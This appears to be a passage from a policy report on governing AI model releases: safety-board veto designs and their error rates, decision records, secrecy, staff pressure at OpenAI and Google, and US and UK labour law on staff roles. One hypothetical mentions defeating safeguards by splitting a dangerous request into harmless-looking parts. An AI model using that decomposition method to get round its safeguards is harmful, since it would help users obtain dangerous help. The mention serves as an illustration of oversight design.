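Giving one body exclusive authority makes the company depend on that body's judgement. In another example with invented figures, a safety board approves 20% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones. The company could add a second board with the same error rates and require both to approve each launch.

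If the two boards make their mistakes independently, both will miss a dangerous model only 4% of the time (20% of 20%). But a safe model must now pass two reviews, each with a 90% chance of approval. It gets through 81% of the time, so the boards wrongly block 19% of safe models.

Whether the second veto is worthwhile depends partly on how many models are dangerous. If 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, one board would on average release one of them and block 9.5 safe models. Two boards would on average release 0.2 dangerous models and block about 18 safe ones. The second veto blocks nearly 11 more safe models for every dangerous release it prevents. If each wrongful block costs $600 million, the second veto is worthwhile only if a dangerous release causes more than about $6.4 billion of harm on average.

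In practice, the boards would probably make some of the same mistakes. They might rely on the same test results from the developer, or hire evaluators who trained together and share assumptions. In one case in the table, half of each board's errors have a cause that affects both boards at once, and the rest are independent.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
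| One board | 20% | 10% |
| Two boards, both must approve, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Two boards, both must approve, half of errors shared | 11% | 15% |
| Two boards, both must approve, identical errors | 20% | 10% |
| Three boards, any two must approve, independent errors | 10% | 3% |

A second veto has smaller benefits and drawbacks when the two boards make the same mistakes. If they always do, the company pays for a second review that never changes the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, which uses a separate team with its own managers and budget to check software that could endanger astronauts. A second board would need the same separation and should run some tests that the first did not.

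The three-board arrangement does better than a single board on both measures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses similar rules for AI chips, under which a change needs a set number of approvers and no single one can block it. It also considers giving every major stakeholder a veto, because advanced AI could affect everyone.

Two boards with separate vetoes preserve the weak form of exclusive authority, because nobody can override either board's refusal. Under the two-out-of-three rule, two boards can outvote the third, so no single board's refusal is final. That rule may produce fewer mistakes, but a company would need enough qualified people to staff three boards whose errors were independent.

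### The record and the named decision-owner

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers keep a record of every important decision, starting before they act. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and what they said, who made the decision, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards.

If a launch were planned for 1 June, the record might show that the developer's security team supplied its tests on 10 May, that an engineer objected on 14 May that the tests left out attacks on hospitals, and that the safety board's chair signed a refusal on 20 May. If the board had approved the launch instead, the record would show whether it had answered the engineer's objection.

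Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, not a committee or a job title, to be responsible for each decision. This makes it clear who is accountable, but it is awkward to apply to a board whose members vote. The chair could sign for the whole board, or the record could name everyone who voted for the decision. Naming people may also make them more afraid of blame, and so more likely to refuse too many releases. To address this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging them on whether they disclosed the evidence, admitted uncertainty and responded to warnings, even if the outcome was bad.

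The paper sets four requirements for a satisfactory account of who can stop a developer: a named person, a date when the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used its stop should say so. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) meets the first three through its named chair, its 2024 resolution and the two delays its chair described in testimony, but there is no publicly known halt or test of one. A supervised drill could show how quickly staff would obey an order to stop.

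Developers would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The danger is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before it has dealt with serious questions about the last one. A review that takes longer than the training is not necessarily a problem. Each developer would state in advance which checks it must finish before starting the next model, and a safety board could use that list as part of its standard for release.

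To show that these ideas are not new, Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms and label each with the question it helps answer. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can refuse, and thirteen who checks it from outside. Ten deal with keeping checks in step with events, such as quarantine for ships and automatic halts in stock trading. Five are about publicity, and the other eight apply to the whole argument.

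The list offers design ideas but is not evidence that they would work for AI. The authors chose the examples to illustrate principles they were already proposing, and they call the examples "purely illustrative". They observe that almost every mechanism began as a single rule adopted by one party, which supports starting small but does not show how often such rules failed. The paper discloses that three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

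### Publication and secrecy

Publication best constrains decision-makers who have something to lose. In Sweden's Council on Legislation, senior judges comment publicly on bills before parliament votes. They cannot stop a bill, but a government that ignores them has to do so openly, and voters can punish it. A safety board with exclusive authority does not answer to voters. Publishing a badly reasoned refusal to release a model might embarrass the board's members, but the model would remain blocked.

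Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between having to explain a decision and facing possible consequences for it. A public record provides only the explanation. Somebody must also be able to discipline the safety board based on what the record shows. The foundation could decline to reappoint members who repeatedly ignored the standard, an appeal panel could send a faulty decision back to the board, and a legislature could change the board's powers. None of them would need the power to approve a particular model, so the board could keep its exclusive authority and still be held accountable for its conduct over time.

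The board should therefore publish how many models it approved, refused or delayed, how long its decisions took, and how often a challenge changed the outcome. It should also record decisions not to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A long run of unanimous votes may be another warning sign. The board could ask one member to argue against whichever decision the others favour, even if that means arguing for release.

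The board can justifiably withhold a working method of attack, instructions for making a pathogen, or details of a weakness in safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed. It can also withhold the names of junior staff who raised objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld, and would never allow an organisation to hide that a record exists. Secrecy about a software flaw could end once most users had installed a fix. Biological information may stay dangerous indefinitely, so outside reviewers with security clearance should read the full record each year.

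The developer needs more detail than the public. Members can show the developer's security staff the test a model failed without publishing it, which would avoid the complaint Anthropic made about the government's letter. Members would find it much harder to justify keeping secret that they refused a release, when they did so, which part of the standard the model failed or how they voted. The SSC, for example, could publish a yearly count of its requests for delay without revealing how anyone could misuse the models.

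## Staff pressure on release decisions and staff seats on the body

A safety board can refuse a release, but employees still influence releases, whatever the charter says, because they build the model, run the tests and can quit. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Employees at Google and other developers have pressed for restraint, with less success. These cases can help in deciding whether staff should sit on a safety board and whether they should have a vote.

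### Why staff have leverage

The law professor Kate Andrias points out in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and train and difficult to replace. She adds that they understand the systems better than the executives who deploy them, and can see risks before regulators or the public do. A testing team that refuses to work on a launch can delay it even if the team has no formal veto.

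The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI researchers will lose their leverage if they succeed in automating their own work. If he is right, staff who want a lasting say over releases have a reason to get it written into the company's rules soon.

A written promise can also fail. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook for twice as much. Facebook had refused to guarantee an independent ethics board, but Google agreed to one. Lovely recounts that the board met in 2015 and never again. In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after Google raised their and their staff's pay and share awards.

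Shares can give employees a financial interest in a release. An outside member of a safety board can agree not to own the developer's stock, but an employee would have to give up part of their pay to do the same. Shares can also discourage criticism. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) describes how OpenAI used departing employees' equity to press them to sign secrecy agreements.

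### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the commercial company. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive and halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him and his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board.

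Much of the four directors' evidence against Altman came from senior staff. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, another of the four, said in an interview that two executives had sent the directors screenshots and documents (transcribed in Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman rejected the accusations of dishonesty when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

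The directors expected Altman to undermine them, so they told almost nobody before dismissing him. Employees therefore had little warning and received only a vague explanation.

By Saturday, Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, had lawyers preparing a new company to house OpenAI's people, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). On Sunday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. Nadella later acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

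OpenAI's directors refused to take Altman back that weekend and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing" OpenAI and complained that the board had given no specific examples of what Altman had done wrong. They threatened to leave but did not commit to it, writing only that they "may choose to resign", as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

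Sutskever signed too, after colleagues had pressed him all weekend to change sides. He testified in 2026 that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

On Tuesday 21 November, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted against him, left the board. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two possible replacements because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later got a seat. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

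### Why almost everyone signed

OpenAI's employees had money at stake in Altman's return, because investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead with the purchase on the assumption that Altman would return. Without him, employees might have lost the chance to sell their shares.

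DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, says one employee thought Altman was not the best chief executive but said millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". Wccftech adds that Microsoft's offer to match OpenAI staff's pay was only verbal and that some staff felt pressured to sign the open letter.

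Pressure came from several sources. Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm had helped draft the petition. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Toner said that people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid to oppose his return.

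Many employees may simply have wanted Altman back. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, replied to Toner that more than 95% of staff had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Toner accepted that some signed because they loved their teams and cared about their work. An unexplained dismissal would also worry staff at any company, and *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) attributes the revolt partly to poor communication from the top. The number of signatures does not separate these motives, so it is weak evidence of how much risk employees thought the company should take.

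### What the episode means for a release veto

The board lost even though its decision was lawful. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors could appoint a new chief executive but could not make anyone work for him. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and changed the directors' view of how best to serve the nonprofit's mission.

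Refusing to release a model requires less cooperation from staff than dismissing a chief executive. After dismissing Altman in 2023, OpenAI needed hundreds of people to keep working under someone else. After a refusal, the model stays off the market even if half the staff resign. But the company board could then fear a collapse and press the safety board to reconsider, or try to change the safety board's powers. Employees could also build a similar model elsewhere. In 2023 Microsoft already had broad access to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could have continued much of their work.

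The 2023 dispute was over a dismissal, and nobody asked employees to choose between a product and a safety objection, so it does not show that staff would revolt against a blocked launch. WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner did, however, complain of inaccurate information about safety processes, and at the 2026 trial Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one.

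WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. A fairer procedure might make staff more willing to accept a safety board's refusal, but nobody knows whether it would be enough if the refusal put their share sale at risk.

The revolt may also have made OpenAI's workforce less cautious. By October 2024, almost half the company's AI safety researchers had left, according to Caputo. At the end of that year, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified that she could have looked for another job in the company but saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. If cautious employees leave after losing a dispute, later staff votes will reflect the views of those who stayed.

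### When staff pressed for restraint

In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter, questioned executives at company meetings and organised online. Google then announced that it would not renew its contract for the project. This is the clearest case of staff ending their company's involvement in a use of AI that management had accepted, but the programme continued, and Palantir, which supplies software to the military, took over the contract.

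Google's employees had less success in April 2026, when the company was negotiating to make its Gemini models available for classified military work. This counts as a release decision here because it would give a selected customer access. More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

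Their main argument was that Google could not monitor how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks cut off from the internet, as The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had proposed contract terms on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but without monitoring it would have had to trust the Pentagon to follow them. The deal went ahead and allowed "any lawful use". An earlier letter in 2026, which TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes, had drawn nearly a thousand signatures from Google and OpenAI employees but did not prevent such deals.

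Since 2018, Google had removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons, so staff could no longer accuse it of breaking its own rule. In 2024 it had fired 50 employees who protested against a contract with the Israeli government. The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2026, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The 600 people were also a small share of Google's workforce, whereas almost everyone at OpenAI had threatened to leave and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Some DeepMind staff in Britain have since turned to a union campaign.

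The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down or hold back a model. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it was hardly a case of staff opposing management.

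OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week earlier, and Altman then said that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to the letter, agreement inside the companies had not led any of them to slow down because each faces intense pressure not to do so alone. That pressure would also affect staff who sit on a safety board. They might favour slower progress across the industry and still vote to release their own company's model because a rival was about to launch.

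Support varied between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the day of publication that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. A list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them (267) anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy for other reasons, but the number suggests that employees can be wary of speaking openly even when their executives agree with them.

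In August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, cited the letter when he called for mandatory safety rules, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). But employees who worry about a particular launch need a quicker and less public way to be heard.

### Three designs for a staff role

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. On 20 May an evaluator finds that users can defeat the safeguards by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. Her manager considers the result unreliable and leaves it out of the summary for the safety board.

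If the safety board has no staff members and no direct contact with employees, it will probably miss the result unless its own experts repeat the test. Its members have no salary or share sale to protect, so they are well placed to judge the evidence they receive. Excluding employees also makes it easier to keep the board's discussions from management. But the evaluator has to persuade her manager, appeal to someone above him or leak the result, and each choice could damage her career.

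In the second design, employees elect one or two voting members of the board. The evaluator could tell one of them about the missing test, and that member would know whom to ask for the full record. These members could also explain to the rest of the board how a safeguard works in practice. They would already know many of the company's technical secrets, so showing them the evidence would add little risk of a leak. The board's private discussions are harder to protect, because colleagues and managers would want to know how the vote was going.

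Sutskever's experience in 2023 shows how hard it is to be both an employee and an overseer. He worked at OpenAI and had a vote on its board, though he was not an elected staff representative. His access helped the directors learn about problems with Altman, but he reversed his position on Altman within days under pressure from colleagues. An elected staff member would depend on colleagues for re-election and on management for pay and promotion. The company could also dissolve the member's team, as OpenAI did with its AGI Readiness team. The member would therefore need a guaranteed job and salary for several years after leaving the board.

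Under the third design, staff have no vote but can refer matters to the safety board and be heard before it decides. Any employee or contractor can send evidence directly to the board's own staff. If a test result contradicts management's summary, or 20 employees sign a referral, the board must hold a hearing and answer in writing before approving the launch. In the example, the evaluator sends in her result on 21 May, the safety board's experts repeat the test, and management has to explain why it left the result out.

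This right of referral would be stronger than an ordinary hotline. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors after the WilmerHale review, but its announcement mentions no duty to answer reports or delay a launch while someone investigates. The right would also let staff take a disagreement past internal reviewers, directly to the safety board. Under the OpenAI procedures that Caputo examined in 2024, for example, the Preparedness team could identify a risk and the Safety Advisory Group could still recommend doing nothing about it.

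| Test | No staff members | Elected staff members with votes | Right to refer and be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Depends on management and the board's own experts | Good where the members have contacts | Good if staff recognise a problem and trust the process |
| Independence | Strongest | Weakened by pay, shares and loyalty to colleagues | Strong, because staff do not decide |
| Confidentiality | Easiest to protect | Discussions may reach colleagues or managers | Discussions stay private, but reports need protection |
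| Fear of reprisal | Staff have no safe route | Elected members are visible and exposed | Lower if the board conceals names |

Anonymity has limits, because if only three people ran a test, management could guess who reported it. The safety board could reduce this risk by regularly requesting complete records from every team, so that a request would not reveal that somebody had complained. Whistleblowers would still need legal protection.

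A group that opposed every launch could also abuse the right of referral by filing a new referral each week. The rules could require new evidence for a second hearing on the same subject and give the body's members five working days to hold it. Management should not be able to reject a referral as too weak to hear.

No design for staff involvement helps if employees don't recognise a warning, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The safety board's experts would therefore still need their own access to test logs.

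### Whether staff should vote

The best argument for staff votes is that employees may be more willing to accept a refusal from a body they helped choose. In 2023, OpenAI's employees did not know why the directors had dismissed Sam Altman. An elected member who had seen the evidence could have told them, without revealing the details, whether the directors had a serious case. That member might also have warned the directors that a sudden dismissal would cause a revolt.

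Andrias argues more broadly that workers should have a say in what they build and how others use it, because executives and investors answer to commercial interests. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in 2026 similarly argued that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). On this view, staff who vote contribute moral judgment that management may lack, as well as technical knowledge.

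One objection to staff seats is that staff would be judging their own work. A researcher who has spent a year on a model may want people to use it and find it hard to admit that its safeguards have failed. Asking such members to step aside would not help much, because so many teams work on a large developer's main model that few well-informed employees would be neutral. Staff might also trade their votes for concessions on pay. The people most exposed to a dangerous release, such as hospital patients during a cyberattack, would have no part in electing the staff members.

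It is also unclear whom an elected member would represent. The Decoder points out that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" disagree among themselves. In comments collected by thezvi, one OpenAI employee called for a coordinated slowdown to survive a "deadly race", while another supported the letter but opposed stopping. OpenAI's 350 signatories were a small minority of its more than 10,000 employees, so they could not have elected a member by themselves in a company-wide vote. If only safety researchers could vote, the member would be better informed but chosen by the people whose tests the board has to check.

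The voting rules could limit the harm. Suppose a safety board has five outside members and two elected by staff, and needs four votes to approve a launch. If both staff members want the launch, perhaps because a share sale depends on it, management needs only two of the five outsiders. The rules could instead require four votes, including at least three from outsiders. Staff could then no longer push through a launch that most outsiders opposed. If both staff members opposed the launch, it would need four outside votes, so employees who saw a danger could still make approval harder.

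A developer setting up its first safety board would do better to start by giving staff the right to refer matters to the board and be heard. The board would then get most of the information staff could provide without giving votes to people who may profit from the launch. The main weakness is that employees may not feel bound by a decision they had no part in making. The board could therefore invite an elected employee to attend hearings and question both sides, but not to stay while members deliberate and vote.

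## Labour law and an exclusive release power

A developer can usually keep its staff off a safety board without breaking labour law. American and British employers have no general duty to negotiate with a union over whether to release a model, although they may have to negotiate over how the release affects pay or working hours. German employees have stronger rights. A works council, which employees elect to represent them, can block some internal deployments, and employees at larger companies also elect members of the supervisory board. Most of these rules are meant to protect workers, so they rarely deal with dangers to the public.

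### What American employers must negotiate

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to negotiate in good faith with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects of bargaining. In *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished them from permissive subjects, which either side may raise but neither may insist on. Borg-Warner had refused to sign any contract without a clause letting all employees, including non-members, vote on the company's final offer before a strike. The Court held that the company could not insist on the clause because it dealt with relations between the union and the employees, not with terms of employment.

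Membership of a safety board is probably a permissive subject too. A union could ask for two seats, but the developer could decline to discuss them, and the union would break the law if it refused to agree on pay until it got them.

Some business decisions are mandatory subjects of bargaining because they directly replace the people a union represents. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), a manufacturer told its maintenance workers' union, four days before their contract expired, that it would give the work to a contractor to save money and that negotiating a new agreement would be pointless. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the decision, since the contractor's workers would do the same jobs in the same plant. Justice Potter Stewart added in a separate opinion that employers need not bargain over decisions at the core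 of running a business, such as what to invest in.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of this decision but not over the decision itself. When a management decision threatens jobs, an employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court also listed product type and design among choices that affect employment only indirectly. Releasing a model is a similar choice, so a union would have little chance of forcing a developer to negotiate over it.

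A union has a better argument about some internal deployments. If a developer replaced 40 of its evaluators with a model, the union could compare the model to Fibreboard's contractor. The developer could reply that it had changed how the business operates, not hired cheaper people to do the same work. Even if the developer won that argument, it would still have to bargain over effects such as severance pay and retraining. The Supreme Court is not known to have overruled *Borg-Warner*, *Fibreboard* or *First National Maintenance*.

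These duties apply only where employees have a recognised union, and no leading American AI developer is known to have one for its researchers. Andrias points out that employers can delay recognition for months or years with legal challenges, and that the penalties for illegally dismissing organisers are very weak. The duty to bargain also covers only an employer's own employees, which leaves out the data annotators, contractors and cloud workers at other firms who help build a model.

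Unions in other industries have won limits on AI. Hollywood writers and actors used strikes to win rules on how studios may use scripts, voices and likenesses. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* adds that unions have secured limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. These agreements restrict how an employer uses AI on its workers or their work, so they are better precedents for internal deployment than for a public launch.

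### Staff committees and managerial employees in the United States

American law can also create legal problems for a developer that wants to involve its staff. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act prohibits employers from dominating a labour organisation or supporting it financially. Congress passed this rule in 1935 to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. The Act defines a labour organisation broadly, as any group in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

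The leading case is *Electromation* (1992). A manufacturer of electrical parts, which had no union at the time, set up committees of employees and managers to discuss matters such as absenteeism and pay. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, ruled that the committees were labour organisations and that the company unlawfully dominated them. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1994.

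A staff panel that advised only on whether a model was dangerous would probably not be a labour organisation, because harm to the public is not a condition of work. The legal risk would grow if the panel also took up complaints about overtime before a launch. The NLRB considers a committee to be "dealing with" an employer if the two exchange proposals and responses. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), it held that committees with authority to run much of a factory were lawful because they exercised management's power instead of making proposals to it. A safety board with staff members and a real veto could therefore face less legal risk than an advisory panel.

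However, employees who hold power over releases can lose their legal protection. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the university's professors were "managerial employees", so the university did not have to bargain with their union. The professors controlled courses, grading and admissions standards, which the Court compared to deciding what a factory makes, on what terms it sells its products and to whom. Staff who vote on AI releases would be making very similar decisions. The National Labor Relations Act gives managerial employees no right to bargain collectively, and does not protect them if the company punishes them for a protest.

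If employees elected two members to a safety board, the ruling would probably affect only those two. The Court said that professionals do not become managers just by using their expertise in routine work, so an engineer who runs safety tests should remain protected. But if a developer let all its researchers vote on every release, the whole group might lose its protection. Letting staff refer evidence to the safety board avoids this, because the board makes the decision.

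*Yeshiva* is a Supreme Court ruling and is not known to have been overruled. *Electromation* and *Crown Cork & Seal* are less secure because a later NLRB majority could reverse them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the agency's members at will. A developer should therefore avoid a design that is lawful only under one of these two NLRB rulings.

### When American law protects a protest

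Section 7 of the Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this can include political advocacy if it relates to their interests as employees (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*). A petition against 80-hour weeks before a launch is clearly protected, but one warning that the model could help terrorists is much less likely to be, because it concerns danger to the public rather than the signatories' own jobs.

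Employees can lose legal protection by attacking their employer's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Employees may lose protection even if they link the criticism to a workplace demand. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), workers at a chain of sandwich shops who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. A federal appeals court ruled that the posters were too disloyal to be protected.

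A public letter from engineers calling their company's new model unsafe would carry a similar risk. The *MikLin* ruling binds courts in only seven central states, not in California, where several of the largest developers are based. The disputes at Google have not settled the question either. Workers complained to the NLRB that Google's dismissals over the 2024 protests against its Israeli contract were retaliation. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings. HR NEWS found no reported outcome of the complaint.

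### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in Britain are trying to use a union to influence how the company deploys its models. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped Google's pledge on AI weapons, and gained support after the Pentagon deal of April 2026. In May, 98% of voters in a ballot of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind backed a request for recognition, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Only existing members could vote, so the result does not measure support among other staff.

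The campaigners want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they also want an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that staff could regain influence through a say in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board.

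An independent ethics body that could block deployments would resemble a safety board. But independence and staff representation are different aims, and a body of outsiders might approve a military contract that most of DeepMind's staff opposed. It is not publicly known whether the campaigners want the body's decisions to be binding.

LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November 2026 the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, quotes a CWU official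 who accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

Staff expected a ballot within months, but no date was known by early December. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that the vote would come soon and that the unions would represent 1,200 people. WIRED reported that they would represent about 1,000 people in product-focused roles.

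Britain made union recognition easier shortly before the campaign's first formal request. Since 6 April 2026, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government announcement *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously, at least 40% of the bargaining unit, the group that the union would represent, also had to vote in favour. In a unit of 1,200 people, that meant at least 480 votes, whereas now 301 are enough if 600 people vote. To have its application accepted, a union must still show that 10% of the unit, or 120 people in this example, are members, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

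Another union, Prospect, has already secured the right to speak to Google's British staff under new rules on workplace access, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. The agreement can help Prospect recruit members but does not oblige Google to negotiate with it.

### What recognition would cover

Even if the DeepMind unions win recognition, British law will not make Google negotiate over who may use Gemini. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer only has to negotiate over "pay, hours and holidays" unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is already relying on this limit, arguing that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on. DeepMind is probably right about what the law can force it to discuss.

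The limit is somewhat looser than it sounds. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), an airline had refused to discuss most of a union's proposals on pilots' schedules, arguing that the law covered only core entitlements that an individual pilot could enforce. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that a proposal only has to relate to pay, hours or holidays. It counted a proposal for a joint committee of managers and union representatives to monitor the schedules, because the schedules determined when pilots worked. But it agreed with the union's concession that a private lounge for pilots on standby had nothing to do with hours.

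DeepMind's unions could use the same reasoning to demand a joint committee on weekend work before launches. They could also propose that anyone who refuses a military project on moral grounds keep their full salary and bonus. That proposal relates to pay, although Google might argue that it is really about which work staff must do. A committee to decide whether to launch a model would be too remote from pay and hours.

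The *Jet2* judges also stressed that a duty to negotiate does not oblige an employer to agree. Google could discuss launch schedules and then reject every proposal. Recognition would therefore threaten a safety board's exclusive authority only if the company chose to share that authority in an agreement.

### Whether a strike over model use would be lawful

A British union may be able to strike lawfully over matters that the employer has no duty to negotiate. In *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026), one DeepMind employee said that staff might discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. Organising a strike normally exposes a union to legal claims because it leads employees to break their contracts. British law protects the union if it follows the rules on ballots and notice and if the strike is part of a "trade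 dispute".

The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed matters. These include terms of employment, the duties of employment and how work is allocated among employees, but not the employer's choice of customers. A dispute about events abroad can qualify only if its outcome is likely to affect the strikers in relation to a listed matter.

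In the closest precedent, *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), staff also objected to where their work would end up. BBC employees threatened to block a satellite broadcast of the FA Cup final because viewers in South Africa, then under apartheid, could receive it. The Court of Appeal ruled against the union, but Lord Denning suggested that there might have been a trade dispute if the union had asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

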